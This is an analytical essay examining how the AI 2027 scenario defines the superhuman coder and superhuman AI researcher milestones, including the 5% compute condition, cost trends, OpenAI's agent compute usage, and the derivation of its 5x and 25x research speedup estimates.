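This makes the milestone depend on compute as well as skill. A company could check whether an AI codes as well as its best engineer by giving a single agent a set of tasks. To find out whether it has an SC, the company must also know how many chips each agent needs, how many chips the company has, and how many researchers it would have employed without AI.

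*AI 2027* sets the share at 5% because it projects that OpenBrain will be using about that much of its compute for research automation when the first SC arrives. The figure has no technical significance of its own.

The definition needs some limit on the share of compute that AI workers use, because chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. AI workers that took up half of a company's chips would greatly reduce the experiments it could run, while workers that needed 5% would have little effect.

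### The condition as an inequality

Let C be the company's total compute, H the number of human researchers in the baseline, and c the compute that one agent needs to work at the required skill and speed. The company needs 30 × H agents, so the condition is

30·H·c ≤ 0.05·C

Dividing both sides by 0.05·H·c gives

C / (H·c) ≥ 600

In other words, the company's compute per researcher must be at least 600 times what one agent uses.

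In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five percent of that is 500,000 chips, which have to run 50,000 agents, so each agent gets 10 chips. OpenBrain's baseline is about 1,670 researchers, which gives it about 6,000 chips per researcher. That is 600 times what each agent gets, just enough to qualify.

The compute that an agent uses, c, depends on the model, the agent's speed and the number of instances that make up the agent. It rises steeply with speed. On the hardware that Dean describes, a copy running 30 times as fast uses as much hardware as 440 slow ones. OpenBrain's 200,000 instances use 2.5 chips each, so it can use four per agent and still have an SC. If an agent needs eight, as a note in the scenario suggests, it uses 20 chips, the ratio falls to 300, and OpenBrain doesn't have an SC.

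### Meeting the condition without a better model

Suppose each agent does need 20 chips. OpenBrain could improve the model until 10 are enough, but it could also qualify with exactly the same model:

| Situation | Chips | Baseline researchers | Chips per agent | C / (H·c) | SC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s figures | 10 million | 1,667 | 10 | 600 | Yes |
| Agents cost twice as much | 10 million | 1,667 | 20 | 300 | No |
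| Same agents, twice the chips | 20 million | 1,667 | 20 | 600 | Yes |
| Same agents, half the baseline | 10 million | 833 | 20 | 600 | Yes |

Baselines can differ between companies, so the same model could be an SC at one company and fall short at a rival with the same chips but twice as many researchers.

A small organisation would find the condition much harder to meet. If a university with 100 researchers and 10,000 chips obtained OpenBrain's 10-chip agents, it could run 50 of them on 5% of its compute, but it would need 3,000 to meet the condition.

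The number of chips each agent may use also depends on whether a definition counts researchers or research engineers. If 40% of OpenBrain's researchers were research engineers, the timelines forecast's definition would allow each agent 25 chips, while the takeoff forecast's definition allows 10.

Buying chips is probably a slow way to qualify, because companies usually hire as they expand. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold. If a company's compute and baseline research staff grew at those rates, its compute per researcher would rise by only 10% to 65% a year. Going from a ratio of 300 to 600 would take between 1.4 and 7 years if each agent still needed the same amount of compute. A company could move faster by opening an unusually large data centre, but otherwise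 most of a quick improvement would have to come from agents that need less compute.

### How long the cost and speed requirements might take

The "cost and speed" gap in the timelines forecast is an estimate of how long that improvement would take. Lifland's median is 6.9 months (80% interval 1 to 48), Jurkovic's is 6 months (1 to 36) and FutureSearch's is 13.5 months (4.5 to 36). For each forecaster, this median is 16% to 18% of the sum of the medians for all the gaps.

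Each month means a month of progress at the 2024 rate, so the calendar time would be shorter if AI had already sped up research. At twice that rate, 6.9 months of progress would take about 3.5 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic based these estimates on how quickly a given level of AI ability has become cheaper. If the gap is a thirtyfold fall in cost, closing it in 6.9 months requires prices to fall about 370-fold a year. FutureSearch's 13.5 months requires a fall of about 21-fold a year, and the 48 months at the top of Lifland's interval requires only 2.3-fold. The forecasters therefore disagree a great deal about how fast prices will fall, even though their medians are only about seven months apart.

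The same document's other method, which extrapolates the length of tasks that AIs can complete, uses a shorter gap of 4 months, with an interval from 0.5 to 30 months. Lifland and Jurkovic shortened it because the AIs in METR's tests were already about 30 times cheaper than humans on the median task, and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average.

But agents could be 30 times cheaper than a human and still not fit on 5% of compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research taste, prices an H100 at $2.50 an hour and an expert's time at $119. At those prices, one of OpenBrain's 10-chip agents costs $25 an hour. In that hour it does 30 hours of the best coder's work, so each hour of work costs about 83 cents, roughly 140 times less than the expert. An agent that used 47 chips would still be 30 times cheaper than the expert, but OpenBrain couldn't fit enough of them on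 5% of its compute.

On these figures, the definition requires a cost ratio nearly five times as large as "30x cheaper". At the rate of price decline implied by Lifland's median, going from human cost to 140 times cheaper would take about 10 months instead of 6.9. The prices are rough, and a top coder at a leading AI company costs much more than $119 an hour, which would make the difference larger.

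### An expensive replication of the Automated Coder

The Automated Coder in the later AI Futures Model also has to fit on 5% of compute, and other milestones in that model have budgets of 5% or 1%. In a discussion of the model, a reader worried that AI was becoming more expensive to use as it took on harder tasks, and imagined a world that achieves the Automated Coder in 2031 but can't afford to deploy it until 2035. Lifland replied that the definition already includes efficiency, so in that world the Automated Coder would arrive in 2035, and the 2031 system would be "a very expensive replication" of its abilities.

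The reader also assumed that the price of a fixed level of intelligence falls by 90% a year. If so, a four-year wait means that the 2031 system costs 10,000 times too much. The company could run a ten-thousandth of the workforce it needs on 5% of its compute, and only a five-hundredth on all its chips. The company might use the AI on a few very valuable problems, but it couldn't replace its coding staff. Calling that system an Automated Coder would make a forecast of its effect on research badly wrong.

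Lifland's answer is less convincing if the wait is shorter. If the AI needed only ten times as much compute as the definition allows, the company could run the full workforce on half of its compute. It could replace all its coders, though it would lose many experiments, and it still wouldn't have an Automated Coder under the definition. Anyone who wants to know when AI will first be able to do the work, however much compute that takes, needs a separate forecast.

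Lifland doubts that the wait would be long, because abilities that are very expensive at first have tended to become cheaper quickly. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 came out about two months after Sonnet 4.5 and used about a fifth as many tokens to reach the same high scores on a test of fixing real software bugs. Each token cost 1 to 1.7 times as much, so the same performance became roughly three to five times cheaper. Lifland presents this as a single data point, and bug-fixing tests are much easier than doing the job of a company's whole coding staff.

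### Buying skill with compute

Skill and cost are separate requirements in the definition, but a company can often get better work out of the same model by spending more on it.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, describes a setting called "ultra" in which four agents work on a task in parallel by default, using more tokens to get a better result. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex work at a computer's command line, this setting raised the strongest model's score from 88.8% to 91.9%, so the model failed about a quarter fewer tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland's agents, which are made up of several instances, rely on the same idea.

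A company can buy only so much skill this way. In the same discussion, Lifland compared two older OpenAI models on METR's tasks. GPT-4o levelled off at tasks that take humans about ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 could do tasks that take them more than two hours. GPT-5 offered no savings on ten-minute tasks, but no practical amount of spending on GPT-4o would have been enough for two-hour tasks. Lifland thinks most of the recent gains came from better models and not from heavier use of them.

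Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark tests how much extra thinking helps with research taste. It has eight open-ended tasks of the kind that AI companies work on, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each run can use up to 40 hours of experiments on a single H100 and 120 hours of real time. The tested AI's thinking doesn't count against the 40 hours.

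The score is a "compute multiplier". If the expert reaches a result after 20 hours of experiments and the AI reaches it after 10, the AI scores 2x. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3x.

To vary the amount of thinking, they ran an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on six of the tasks at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. They then added a fourth set-up, in which the model had to keep working during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The score rose with the number of tokens across the four set-ups. The fourth used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as maximum effort alone, at a 53% higher total cost.

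The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have brought no gain, or even a small loss. The steady rise across all four set-ups and the change in how the model worked both make some benefit more likely. Without any further training, the model worked more like a careful researcher. It often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment, listed in advance the results that would make it stop a run, and searched the literature much more widely.

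A gain of 1.38x equals about 1.4 months of progress at the benchmark's recent rate. In the fourth set-up, the scores of Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5 were statistically indistinguishable, but Opus 5.0 cost 42% more to run. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because there were only six tasks and the intervals were so wide. But it suggests that a company could get similar research taste either by using a newer model or by spending more on an older one.

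An AI's running costs can also change when its skill does not. In preliminary experiments, a small change that let the tested AI reuse more of its earlier processing cut its running costs to about a fifth, with no measurable effect on its performance. A company close to the 5% limit might cross it through a similar improvement.

This makes it hard to say how much of a milestone is skill. A model meets the SC definition if some way of running it is good enough and also uses little enough compute. OpenBrain's AI might stay within the compute budget with four instances per agent, but need eight to match the best coder and so exceed the budget. Whether its engineers described the remaining problem as one of skill or of compute would be largely up to them.

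*TasteVal* also shows how much a sensible compute share depends on the size of the experiments. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. If the run used the full 40 hours on the H100, $100 of that went to the experiments and about $180 to the AIs. A 5% share for the AIs would be far too small for research on this scale. Leading companies run much larger experiments, so the AI workers' share can be much smaller there.

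### How much compute OpenAI's agents use

In its July announcement, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models to help with coding) had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a doubling about every 27 days. OpenAI cautioned that such measures of adoption alone don't show research progress.

The announcement says the share grew 100-fold but doesn't give the share itself. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have grown from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.001% to 0.1%. The figure is also a share of research compute, while the SC definition uses the company's whole compute budget. If research used half of that budget, 5% of the whole would be 10% of research compute.

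Over the same six months, the number of tokens that agents used inside OpenAI rose only about 22-fold. If the two figures cover the same work, each token's share of research compute more than quadrupled, perhaps because researchers had moved to larger models. A growing compute share can therefore mean that agents are doing more work, that each piece of work takes more compute, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues looked in September for data on the share of R&D spending that AI companies devote to inference, and found none. They suppose it is still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments. The share matters in their model because an efficient company spends more on whatever adds more to its research. If AI labour accounted for 5% of research spending, increasing that labour by 1% would add about 0.05% to research effort, and doubling it would add roughly 3.5%. A company with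 agents as good as SCs would probably want to spend more than 5% on AI labour, which could also raise its progress multiplier.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000 each, at the prices that outside customers pay. In November, Udinmwen reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an Epoch AI analysis by Emberson, found that the dollar value of this usage had recently been doubling about once a month.

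Five percent of OpenBrain's compute comes to 300 chips per researcher, or $18,000 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour. The $600 would pay for 10 chips running around the clock, which is the share of one of the 30 agents each researcher has in *AI 2027*. OpenAI's heaviest users had already passed the full $18,000.

The August figures also allow a rough guess at the share itself. If the top tenth used at least $7,000 each a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average was at least $940, enough for about 16 chips. With OpenBrain's 6,000 chips per researcher, that would be about 0.3% of all compute. If OpenAI had only 600 chips per researcher, it would be 2.6%. The true share could be lower, because OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models than it charges customers. It could also be higher, since $940 is a minimum. By December, several more months of growth could have raised the share above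 5%.

Reaching 5% wouldn't in itself bring OpenAI closer to having an SC. The clause limits how much compute the required workforce may use, so if each agent came to need more compute, the company could use a larger share of its compute on agents and end up further from the milestone.

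## How AI 2027 reached speedups of 5 and 25

To estimate the speedup of 5 for the superhuman coder (SC), Kokotajlo and Lifland listed what a company could do with almost unlimited coding labour and guessed how much each change would help. For the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), they tried three methods, rejected the highest result and kept the other two, which were close to 25. The requirements of 30 times the speed and 30 times the number of agents have little effect on the SC estimate, but they are direct inputs to the SAR calculations.

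### The superhuman coder's 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide software research into experiment selection, which includes interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which includes coding, running and monitoring experiments. An SC has to automate only implementation.

AI 2027 describes a typical month in which most of the company's compute goes to one large training run and several research teams share the rest. Each team does a small training run about once a week, after testing its code in even smaller runs. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments.

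An SC would make the coding part of this cycle at least 30 times as fast by definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this to about 100, because the company would also have 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best. They don't explain why the figure is 100 and not 60 or 200, but it makes little difference to the length of the cycle. Suppose half of each cycle is coding, and the other half is work that an SC can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If coding goes s times as fast, then

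speedup of the cycle = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

With coding 10 times as fast, the cycle is 1.82 times as fast. With coding 100 times as fast, it is 1.98 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double it. Other shares of coding show the same pattern:

| Coding's share of the cycle | Coding 10x as fast | 30x | 100x | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.94 | 1.98 | 2 |
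| 80% | 3.57 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 5 |

Faster coding alone could therefore give a 5x speedup only if coding took up more than four fifths of the cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland get their 5x in another way, from how a company could use its experiment compute once coding is almost free:

| Change | Estimated speedup | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
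| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| All five together | 3.4 to 10 | 5.8 |

(The middles are geometric means, the square root of the low end times the high end, which suit factors that multiply.)

Flexible prioritisation contributes the most. Companies spread their chips over several projects, partly because no single team can keep all of them busy. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that if the best team got all the chips instead of a fifth, it would now work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would mostly sit idle while the team wrote its next experiment. They think the team would work about 5 times as fast if it had an SC.

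A simple example gives similar numbers. Suppose a team spends 10 hours coding and then 10 hours running its experiment on a fifth of the chips. Giving it all the chips cuts the run to two hours and the cycle from 20 hours to 12, a 1.7x speedup. If an SC has already cut the coding to six minutes, having all the chips cuts the cycle from 10.1 hours to 2.1, a 4.8x speedup. If coding is only 10 times as fast, the speedup is 3.7x. The exact coding speed affects the speedup from extra chips a bit more than it affects the cycle as a whole, but 10x coding already brings most of the benefit.

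Moving chips to the best project helps the company only if some projects are more valuable than others. Suppose it splits its chips evenly among five projects, and an experiment on the best one is worth three times as much as an experiment on any other. Moving all the chips to the best project would then make the company's research 2.1 times as productive, which is the middle of the estimated range.

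Smaller experiments save compute, which lets a team start the next experiment sooner. The company could also shift towards research that needs little compute, such as building elaborate software around existing models. But some methods only work at large scale. One researcher Forethought interviewed suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that had tested it only on small models might have dropped a very useful technique.

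The estimates for less waste and fancier experiments rely on the bug checks, constant monitoring and more complicated experiments that plentiful coders make possible.

The range of 3.4x to 10x for the total assumes that the five guesses are independent, so a guess that is too high tends to offset one that is too low. They probably aren't independent, because most of them depend on how far extra coding can make up for a shortage of chips. The total would be 1.9x if all five were at the low end and 18x if all were at the high end. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their uncertainty is wider than the 3.4x to 10x range.

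AI 2027 then lowers the 5.8 to 5. An SC would probably have some research taste and could build better training environments, which would raise the figure. But there may be unforeseen bottlenecks, time for thinking and planning may run short sooner than expected, and a similar calculation for the SAR gives an implausibly high answer.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the five ranges and didn't calculate any of them from the definition's requirement that coders be 30 times as fast as the best human. They could have made much the same guesses if the requirement had been 15 or 60 times.

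The 5x also affected the forecast of when the first SC would arrive, because the model interpolated the speedups between early 2025 and the SC. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post introducing AI Futures Project's new model, acknowledges that these intermediate speedups were too high, partly because of a bug. Lowering them and properly accounting for diminishing returns delayed the SC's forecast arrival by about two years.

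### Does Amdahl's law limit the speedup?

The formula for the research cycle is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speedup of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland had heard people cite the law against large progress multipliers, arguing that if researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't speed up, such as gathering data from people, AI can't make research more than 10 times as fast.

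Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes researchers keep doing the same experiments. An AI could be no help with implementing experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but be far better than people at choosing them. If the experiments it chooses are three times as valuable, research goes three times as fast, even though implementation takes as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect AI-generated data to replace much of the data gathered from people.

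The reply is correct, but it supports the 25x speedup better than the 5x. Its example depends on choosing better experiments, which an SC doesn't have to be good at. An SC can make each experiment more valuable only through better code, for example by removing bugs or testing several variables at once. Better code could still raise the speedup above the limit in the table, but how far depends on whether researchers can make good use of a lot of extra code.

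Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI, so even instant coding would only let them do twice as much of everything else. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of code, they would then have no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that they found uses for extra code beyond running more of the same experiments.

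Kwa uses a standard economic formula for how much more a researcher produces when coding goes g times as fast and nothing else speeds up:

uplift to a researcher's output = [0.5·g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If σ is 0, it can't do so at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the uplift approaches the square root of g. The results for an SC's coding speeds differ a great deal:

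| σ | Coding 10x as fast | 30x | 100x | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 | no limit |

Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5. Otherwise Anthropic's researchers would be coding more than 23 times as fast as before while spending less than 17% of their time on it, which seems unlikely. The eightfold increase in code would then mean that researchers are about 2.3 to 2.9 times as productive, depending on the model, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. These are Kwa's views, and others at METR disagree. AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If AI-written code were 1.83 times as long, researchers would be only 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive.

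The table shows researchers' productivity, but research as a whole speeds up less because it also needs compute. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speedup is roughly the uplift to researchers raised to the power 0.55. With coding 100 times as fast, the overall speedup would be 1.9x if σ is 0.5 and 3.5x if σ is 1. Researchers would have to be about 19 times as productive to reach 5x. On these assumptions, the SC's 5x looks somewhat too high, unless the SC also helps substantially with work other than coding. A σ well above 1 would allow a much larger speedup.

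Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected more broadly in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). AI research also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities, and better choices of experiments won't always make up for a slow one. Newman added that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter with speedups as small as 2x. In the discussion under the post, Newman imagined research as 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI can't help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work takes as long as before, and research can go at most 100 times as fast.

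Greenblatt replied that this couldn't happen with an SAR. By definition, an SAR is at least as good as the best researchers at anything that would otherwise hold the research up, and it works 30 times as fast. The ten activities would therefore speed up 30-fold too, which raises the limit from 100x to 3,000x. Newman agreed that the objection relied mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

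The remaining objection is about timing. An AI that is still poor at ten necessary activities isn't yet an SAR, and fixing those weaknesses might take much longer than the forecast's four years of human research between SC and SAR. Newman accepted this as a fair description of the disagreement.

In Greenblatt's view, only compute can limit the SAR's speedup. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, Greenblatt would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast, because pure mathematics needs hardly any chips. AI research does need chips, so its speedup depends on how much more researchers could learn from the same number of them. Greenblatt thought the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high, but that its human-only times were somewhat too long, which partly offsets the high multipliers.

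The objection is stronger against the SC, because people still do everything except coding. Greenblatt agreed that it applies there, though perhaps without much effect on the forecast. Newman's later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, argued that automating 80% of an engineer's work wouldn't make research anywhere near 5 times as fast. Even if people became 5 times as productive, research would speed up by less than that, because progress also depends on compute and data. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it would be about 2.4 times as fast.

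### A list of factors that gave 417x

For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland first used the same approach as for the SC. They listed the ways in which SARs could speed up research beyond what SCs would already have achieved:

| Change | Estimated further speedup | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Experiment design, debugging and early stopping | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
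| Smaller experiments | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Blind spots from lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Better research taste through quantity | 2 to 8 | 4 |
| Better research taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 | 2.7 |

The middle estimates multiply to about 74, and the SC's 5x speedup brings the total to about 370x. The published estimate, from a simulation, is 417x, with a 90% interval from 130x to 1,900x. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject it because it "feels too high".

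Multiplying these factors is a problem because they overlap. Stopping a bad experiment early saves less compute if the experiment was small, and saves nothing if better taste would have prevented it. Flexible prioritisation appears in both the SC's list and this one, and the two middle values together give 4.5x. In the example with five projects, moving all the chips to one project could gain at most 5x, even if the other four were worthless.

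To reach the 25x that Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on, these seven factors would have to multiply to 5 instead of 74. The SC's 5.8x comes from the same method, with fewer factors and narrower ranges. Since the method was off by a factor of about 15 for the other milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland seem to have had good reason to lower the SC's figure by more than they did.

### The step-by-step estimate of 26x

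The second method starts with the company's existing staff and changes them one step at a time:

| Step | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 |
| The company has 30 times as many workers | 3 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 |
| Everyone is a copy, so diversity falls | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| Total | 26 (90% interval 8 to 139) |

The first three steps multiply to 52.5, and the middle of the diversity range, about 0.49, brings this down to 26.

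Both 30s are inputs to this calculation. The 7 is the 30x speed, reduced for the shortage of experiment compute, and the 3 is a guess about the effect of having 30 times as many workers. If the definition had required only 10 times the speed and 10 times as many workers, the same assumptions would give about 4 for speed and 2.1 for the number of workers, and the total would be about 10x, even though the AI's skill would be the same.

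The 2.5 for skill comes from a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research at the friends' company would go if everyone were as good as its best employee than if everyone were only as good as its median employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4x before seeing the answers, and the median answer was 6.25x.

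A real company is somewhere between these two versions, since it already employs its best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it is halfway between them in multiplicative terms, so bringing everyone up to the level of the best would speed up research by a factor of √6.25, or 2.5. Their 90% interval for this speedup is 1.25 to 5.

The halfway figure is a guess. If the best researchers already choose the direction for everyone else, the company may get much of the benefit of their skill today, and the true factor would be lower. It would be higher if good ideas are often lost because less able people carry them out.

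The survey's median figure for research taste alone was 3.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this lower figure for the milestone after the SAR, because a company with superhuman researchers may no longer be short of engineering. That reasoning also seems to apply to the SAR, since by this step the company already has 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast. Using √3.25, or about 1.8, would reduce the total from 26x to about 18x.

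Kokotajlo and Lifland also take differences in salary as evidence that the best researchers are much better than the median. Epoch AI, in an analysis of superstar AI researchers' pay, calls this the "naive explanation" for such gaps. Very high pay doesn't require a very large difference in skill. Someone who makes a $2 billion research budget 5% more productive is worth $100 million a year to the company.

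### Interviews with five researchers

The third method uses Forethought's interviews from March 2024, about a year before *AI 2027* came out. The interviewers spoke to five current or former employees of leading AI companies, contacted through the interviewers' professional networks. The imagined company had 30 copies of every employee, each with the same abilities as the original but 30 times the speed, and its compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

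After asking about one of the researchers' own past projects, the interviewers turned to the pace of progress at leading companies as a whole. They asked how long it would take the automated company to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. They also asked how much particular improvements would help:

| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better use of resources |
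|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3x | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 2 | 3.3x | 1.5–2x | less than "no bugs" | more than "no bugs" | about the same as "no bugs" |
| 3 | 20x | 2–5x | 2–4x | 10x | 10–100x |
| 4 | 2.5–10x | 2–5x | 2–5x | very large | little |
| 5 | 3–10x | 1.05x | 1.1–1.15x | 1.15–1.2x | 1.05x |

Forethought summarises the researchers' answers about overall pace as roughly 2x to 20x and stresses how uncertain the researchers were. One researcher expected the company to use some of its extra labour to get more chips, for example by having its AIs earn money, because experiment compute would be the main bottleneck.

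The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected 3 years of progress to take less than 4 months, a 10x speedup, but expected 10 years of progress to take 3 or 4 years. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger speedup over 10 years than over 3. One interviewee thought the company would soon use up the easy improvements and then need more compute. Another thought that a new paradigm, comparable to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), would open up a lot of new research.

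The columns on particular improvements help check the SC's 5x because they cover most of the same changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that flexible prioritisation would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Three of the five researchers expected less than that from better use of resources, and one interviewee thought companies already use their chips very efficiently. For researchers 1 and 5, all four improvements together would give less than 2x, even with unlimited labour of every kind. Researcher 3's answers multiply to about 2,800x, far above the 20x they gave for the overall pace.

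Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the researchers' separate answers multiply to about 14x on average, compared with about 5x when the researchers estimated the overall pace directly. The difference comes from the optimists, since the product for researchers 1 and 5 is lower than their direct estimate. Multiplying factors seems to exaggerate whatever view a person already has, which is another reason to put little weight on the 417x.

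### Turning 5x into 24x

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the interviews as a median speedup of about 5x, with a 90% interval from 1.25x to 20x. This estimate depends heavily on researcher 3. The geometric mean of each researcher's average answer is 5.1x for all five researchers and 3.6x without researcher 3.

AI 2027 then makes two corrections. The first is to multiply by 2, because the interviewers asked about AI progress as a whole and only about half of that comes from software. Doubling 5x gives 10x. The exact figure is 9x (half of 9 plus half of 1 is 5), but the difference is small.

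AI 2027 multiplies by 2.5 because the interviewees imagined copies of every employee, while SARs are all as good as the best researcher. The step-by-step estimate uses the same figure, from the same survey of eight people. Together the corrections give 25x. The published result, which allows for the uncertainty in each part, is 24x, with a 90% interval from 5x to 112x.

The interviewees' scenario also differed from the SAR definition by giving the copies their own compute, as the interviewers were to explain if a researcher asked. SARs have to run on the company's chips, but the difference is minor if they use only 5% of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that research with a tenth of the compute would go 40% as fast. By that guess, losing 5% of the compute would slow research by about 2%, and losing half would slow it by about a quarter.

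A much more important difference is that only the step-by-step estimate accounts for lost variety. Copies of the best researcher are less varied than thirty copies of every employee, which are as varied as the original staff. The step-by-step estimate includes a penalty of about one half for this. The interview-based estimate adds the benefit of replacing everyone with the best researcher but leaves out the penalty, which would reduce the 24x to about 12x.

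Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25x because the 26x and the 24x had "surprisingly converged". The two methods agree less well when applied to the same company. For a company with 30 copies of each existing employee, all working 30 times as fast, the step-by-step method gives 7 × 3, or 21x, while the interviews give about 10x for software progress. The final figures are so close because only the step-by-step method then applies the diversity penalty.

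The interviews are probably the better guide to what such a company could do, because the researchers considered the whole scenario and knew how their companies worked. But only five researchers were interviewed, and Forethought thinks they mostly represent people who expect fairly fast progress. They also answered in early 2024, before anyone had seen agents write most of a leading company's code. The intervals for both estimates include both 12x and 25x.

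## Hypothetical companies with slower and faster staff

The estimates behind the 25x ask how much a company would gain from a faster and larger workforce. Ryan Greenblatt's thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also asks how much a company would lose if its staff were slower and fewer. It compares three hypothetical AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
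|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Staff quality | Today's median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per worker | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Total compute (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

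NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. The differences in working time represent differences in speed. AutomatedCorp represents a company that has 10 million chips, like NormalCorp, but whose AI staff work 50 times as fast. They do 50 years of work in one calendar year, so for each year of work they have only as much compute as 200,000 chips would provide in an ordinary year. SlowCorp's staff work at one-fiftieth the speed of NormalCorp's, so they have far more compute for each hour of work.

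The argument has two premises:

1. SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match all of SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks.
2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big an improvement as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Both steps give the staff 50 times as much working time, add workers and raise their quality.

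If both are true, AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20x, but the post doesn't explain how to get from the minimum of 10x to 20x.

The argument also works in reverse. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better than NormalCorp. The argument counts against the view that slow staff would greatly harm a company but fast staff would hardly help it.

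Greenblatt considers this one of the biggest cruxes in the debate about AI automating its own research, and thinks that a speedup above 15x would make an explosion of software progress likely. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Greenblatt gave a median estimate of four or five years of AI progress in a single year once AIs match the top human experts at AI research. That estimate is compatible with an initial speedup of 20x, because improvements become harder to find and better software has to make up for the missing growth in compute.

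### Comparing the two steps

To allow for diminishing returns to extra workers, Greenblatt makes AutomatedCorp's staff 50 times as large as NormalCorp's but cuts SlowCorp's only fivefold, from 4,000 people to 800. One commenter still thought 10x more likely than 20x, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that the number of workers is a fairly small part of the change. Even with an exponent of 0.4, about the harshest penalty Greenblatt had heard of, 50 times as many workers are worth about as much as making the original staff 5 times as fast, and AutomatedCorp's staff are also 50 times as fast.

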